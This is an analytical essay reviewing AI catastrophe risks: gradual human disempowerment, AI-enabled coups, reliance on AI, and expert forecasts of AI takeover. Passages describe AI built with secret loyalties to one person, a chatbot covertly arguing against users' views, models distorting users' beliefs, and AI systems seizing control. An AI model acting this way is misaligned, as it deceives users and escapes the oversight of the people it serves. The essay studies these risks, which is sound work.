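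Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who would still be human. If AI did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. He argues that competition gives companies a reason to let AI run a business, but no reason to let it keep the profits.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may not protect people during rapid change, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution. Owners can also lose control of something that remains theirs in name. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes on the king's behalf, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. In both examples, though, the power passed to other people, which supports Davidson's view that power is more likely to end up with a small group of humans than with no humans. Most people could still lose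 power, because Davidson expects only a small fraction of humanity to own much capital.

People would also keep their votes and legal rights. Retired people show that a state can look after citizens whose labour it doesn't need, partly because they vote in large numbers. But younger workers pay for those pensions and hope to receive one themselves, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their parents. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that needs neither workers nor soldiers, and whose AI could detect and stop a protest before it grew.

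The evidence from oil-rich states is mixed. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil and has remained one. Established institutions can apparently outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it has never faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

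Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as consumers. AI may produce most films, news and conversation, but he argues that producers will have to please people as long as people have the money. He also expects people who let AI exploit their weaknesses to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing.

This assumes that people's wishes are independent of what they watch and read. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences people use to judge it, so they may experience a harmful change only as a change in what they want. That could happen, but it is hard to test, because contentment would seem to confirm the claim and discontent would not clearly refute it. Comparing groups that use AI to different degrees would be more informative than asking people whether they feel any loss.

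Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their interests politically and warns them truthfully when they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such delegates, among other remedies, but they don't think it would be enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. An AI that works for a tax office would probably serve the office rather than the taxpayer.

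Honest advice might not prevent a harmful race either. Suppose two rival governments would both rather keep people in charge (worth 3 to each) than both hand over to AI (worth 2 to each). If only one hands over, it gains an advantage and gets 4, while its rival gets 1. Each does better by handing over, whatever the other does, so a loyal AI adviser would recommend it to both, and each would end up with 2 instead of 3. Davidson replies that only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, that AI could help them reach an agreement, and that they could punish anyone who broke it because they would face the same choice repeatedly.

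Davidson also argues that slow change allows correction, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have better AI to help them solve it. The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps before it has its largest effects, because they will react to what they think is coming.

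Davidson is probably right that people would resist, but they would also need a way to succeed. A strike threatens an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Countries that restricted AI to protect their citizens might also lose influence to countries that did not. Time therefore helps most if people act while they still have bargaining power, which is a reason not to follow his suggestion of leaving most of the work until later.

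The argument gives good reasons to expect that ordinary workers and voters could lose much of their influence, but it is less clear why the leaders of the most powerful states and companies would all give up theirs. Davidson can imagine this happening even if AI does what its developers want, but guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

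### When a small group uses AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Those few would keep their agency and gain power over everyone else, who would lose agency. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires someone to intend it, and it could happen quickly.

Anyone attempting a coup today needs many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted within hours to end it. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A leader with enough AI systems to replace soldiers and officials would have much less to fear from such reluctance.

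Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI that is loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone could secretly build this kind of loyalty into AI that other institutions, including the armed forces, then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

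Making AI do what its developers want doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system is ideal for someone planning a coup. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful models. But wider access means more people who might misuse a model or let someone steal it, so the measures that best prevent coups may conflict with those that best prevent biological attacks.

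A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever undo it. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when supporters defected or when another country intervened. AI could make defections less likely and might keep carrying out a dead ruler's wishes, but a single national coup would still leave other countries free. To prevent any reversal, the ruler would have to dominate the world, or several such regimes would have to divide it among themselves. Even then, a human could decide to give power back, an option that might not exist if AI systems had taken power for themselves.

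Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to choose their three greatest worries from 24 AI risks. About 23.5% chose the concentration of power, more than chose any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. The survey's category for concentration of power also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some of these experts may not have been thinking of a coup.

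### Evidence on dependence, work and persuasion

AI companies have delegated more of their work to AI than most organisations have. Anthropic's models, for example, write most of its code and do a growing share of its research. This is strong evidence that these companies increasingly rely on AI, but not that they are unable to stop. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 showed that its managers could still halt important work, but not that the company could do its research without AI for a year while its rivals kept using it.

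People may start to lose influence well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the people in them let AI shape their judgements, important work could drift away from human values even with a person involved in all of it. The study also examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others, so consumer choice is less likely to correct the problem.

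The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. The International AI Safety Report found no significant effect on overall employment so far, but possible effects on junior workers in jobs exposed to AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

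The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but that the total number employed has not discernibly fallen. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). This suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline there.

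None of these studies measures people's influence. A young programmer who can't find work has lost income and some bargaining power, but can still vote and may find another job. Steady employment wouldn't refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, because under that argument wages could rise before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the share of popular culture those systems produce.

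Experiments on persuasion give some reassurance about hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot on 3,160 people that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 21 points.

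This is evidence that AI can't easily change people's views without their noticing. But the experiment tested only one policy over two months, whereas cultures change over decades, and AI may also influence people indirectly through their friends, schools and news. The large effect of open persuasion is consistent with the earlier experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters. Whoever controls the most popular chatbots could use open persuasion during an election, though users would have a chance to notice and object.

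Several studies suggest that relying on AI can weaken people's judgement. The *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online mentions early findings that this reliance reduces critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it properly. If the officials who supervise a government's AI lost the habit of questioning it, their formal right to overrule it would protect people less.

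The clearest example comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. Several months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients they examined without AI. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the decline. If the doctors lost skill, they could probably regain it with practice, but a hospital would notice the loss only if it kept checking how well they worked without AI.

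## How likely experts think these outcomes are

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates of the danger from AI that range from a fraction of 1% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. People often compare these numbers directly, although one expert may be estimating the chance of human extinction, another the chance that AI systems take control, and a third the chance of a $100 billion loss by 2030.

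### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to name their greatest worries and to judge how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or had made at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

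The experts rated only the risks they said they knew well. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. On average, they gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance. About 120 experts said they had the expertise to rate the first risk, and 84 the second. The 95% intervals, about 17 to 26% and 15 to 28%, show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure how accurate such experts are. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, both averages fell to 12%.

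Both figures are for catastrophic harm, not extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected huge financial losses but few deaths could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a deadly pandemic. A million people are about 1 in 8,000 of those now alive, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that every year.

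The survey's categories also don't match the three pathways. "Cyberattacks and weapons" covers malicious software, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so it combines the jailbreaking and autonomous weapons pathways in one number. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm that malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents might cause, and Saeri and colleagues accept that AI help with a biological weapon could belong in either category. The closest match to the superintelligence pathway is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 9% if practical measures are taken, but the threshold for a catastrophe was again far below extinction.

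### Forecasts of much greater harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a much higher threshold: a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, about such a catastrophe. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

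For 2030, Saeri's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times as high as the panel's. Much of the gap probably comes from the threshold, because the panel's answers changed just as much when the question changed. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

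### What Hinton, Amodei, Hubinger, Christiano and LeCun are estimating

Individual estimates vary even more in what they describe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more worried about AI takeover. He warned that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He gave numerical estimates in November.

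Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% over the following year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" as a result, which is a weaker claim than predicting extinction.

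The table adds estimates that Scribner collected from Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun.

| Who | When | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, by deaths, money or other harm | To 2030 | 21.5% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of humanity | By 2050 | 2% |
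| Amodei | September 2025 for the 25% figure | "Catastrophic outcome" or extinction, depending on the report | Next few decades, in one report | 10–25% or 25% |
| LeCun | April 2026 | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust |
| Hinton | August 2026 | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
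| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover if companies fail to act | Three years | Near 50% |

Hubinger and Christiano both give a number near 10%, but Hubinger's is for a ten-year period, which is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Christiano's estimate for the coming year is about ten times as high, though for an outcome that people might survive. Someone could consistently hold both views. LeCun's answer can't be turned into a number without knowing how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

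Christiano has also given a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, developers could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The figure is an estimate of what AI could do, and reading it as the chance of a takeover would overstate his one-year estimate of that chance about threefold.

Estimates often change as people repeat them. Scribner reports Amodei's estimate as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, turns Christiano's 50% into the chance that "things end disastrously" if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly, then restates "within the next decade" as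 "by 2030", which shortens the period by more than half.

### Why the estimates are hard to check

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number and calling it P(doom), short for the probability of doom. Hinton, who has given his own estimate, similarly told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI takeover the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. But no AI takeover has ever happened, and one might leave nobody able to check the forecasts. Years without a takeover are also weak evidence about which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a takeover each year and another gives 1%. The first forecast implies about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of ten years without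 a takeover, and the second implies about 90% (0.99^10). Ten such years would therefore favour the more optimistic forecaster by only about 2.6 to 1.

The answers also depend on who takes part. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people whose responses they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues, and specialists may worry especially about the risk they study. About 79% of the participants were in Europe or North America.

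The comparison between experts and superforecasters has a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the 22 people in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* because they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion produced little agreement. Like LeCun and Yampolskiy, the people they compared on existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes rather than current facts. Better evidence could therefore bring them closer, though some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

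The method of averaging also affects the reported estimates. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very worried participants can greatly raise the mean without changing the median. If nine people say 2% and one says 50%, the median is 2% but the mean is 6.8%.

In September 2026, the institute's median forecast from four leading AI models gave a 6% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, three times its expert panel's figure. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other kinds. This caveat applies here because forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe is very different from answering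 a traditional question.

### Forecasters were too slow on AI progress

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

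The errors were often large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a programming test by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

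These mistakes give some reason to raise estimates of the danger. The institute's expert panel put the chance of the AI catastrophe it was asked about happening by 2050 at 2% overall, 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would presumably move towards 5%, which is a large increase, but would still be far less worried than Christiano.

A stronger conclusion would require evidence that experts also underestimate how much harm a given level of AI would do. Todd's results don't show this, because he mainly scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue. A forecaster could be wrong about how quickly AI learns mathematics but right that people will keep control of it. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, which suggests that capabilities can improve much faster than the wider world changes.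 But GDP is a poor guide to catastrophe, because an AI company could lose control of its models before they had much effect on the rest of the economy.

### Why the three risks don't add up

If two or more risks can happen together, adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one will happen. In Saeri's survey, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so adding them would give an impossible total of more than 180%. The researchers warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

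The three pathways share causes. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance of an intense AI race between two powerful states. If there is a race, an AI-assisted pandemic, a war that autonomous weapons escalate and an AI takeover each have an independent 20% chance of happening. Without a race, none of them happens. Each disaster then has an overall chance of 10%, and adding the three gives 30%. But the chance of at least one is 24.4%, because the disasters can happen together, and their shared cause makes this more likely.

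The shared cause also makes multiple disasters more likely. In the example, the chance of two or more is 5.2%, compared with 2.8% if the three 10% risks were independent. This matters because a society already coping with a pandemic would be less able to resist a takeover. But an agreement that prevented the race would remove all three dangers.

One disaster can also set off another. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's concern that a rival state could steal a leading company's models. The company would then find it harder to stop, even if it discovered that its systems were dangerously uncontrollable, because the thief could continue. If a takeover followed, a cyberattack would be part of its cause. Someone who estimated each pathway separately might count that catastrophe twice or miss it. Carlsmith's calculation, for example, covers takeover by any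 route, so it may already include some takeovers that begin with a war or a theft.

### Whether the warnings are hype or a distraction

Some critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem very powerful to investors. ABC News quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who calls the arguments "sci-fi" and says they help leading AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. He also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks.

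A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. AI companies also have reasons to play down the danger, since frightened governments may restrict their products. Some warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

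Sincere warnings can still be wrong, so estimates from people with no stake in AI companies are more useful. Superforecasters have generally given much lower estimates than the most worried specialists, but they have a poor record of predicting AI progress, which makes their estimates less reassuring.

The second charge is that discussing extinction takes attention that should go to present harms. Shendruk says the numbers distract from what is really going on, and Koçak and colleagues describe critics who consider misinformation and disruption to jobs more serious and more imminent. A legislature that spends a year on superintelligence may neglect fraud. However, in experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Reading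 headlines is very different from dividing up a budget, so governments might still make the trade-off that the critics fear.

Some measures help with both kinds of harm. A single model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so Saeri and colleagues argue that protecting its weights and filtering its inputs and outputs can reduce several risks together. Other measures mainly address one kind of harm and compete for money and staff. Examples are testing models for misalignment, which does little for someone refused a loan by a faulty algorithm, and retraining workers, which does little to prevent a takeover.
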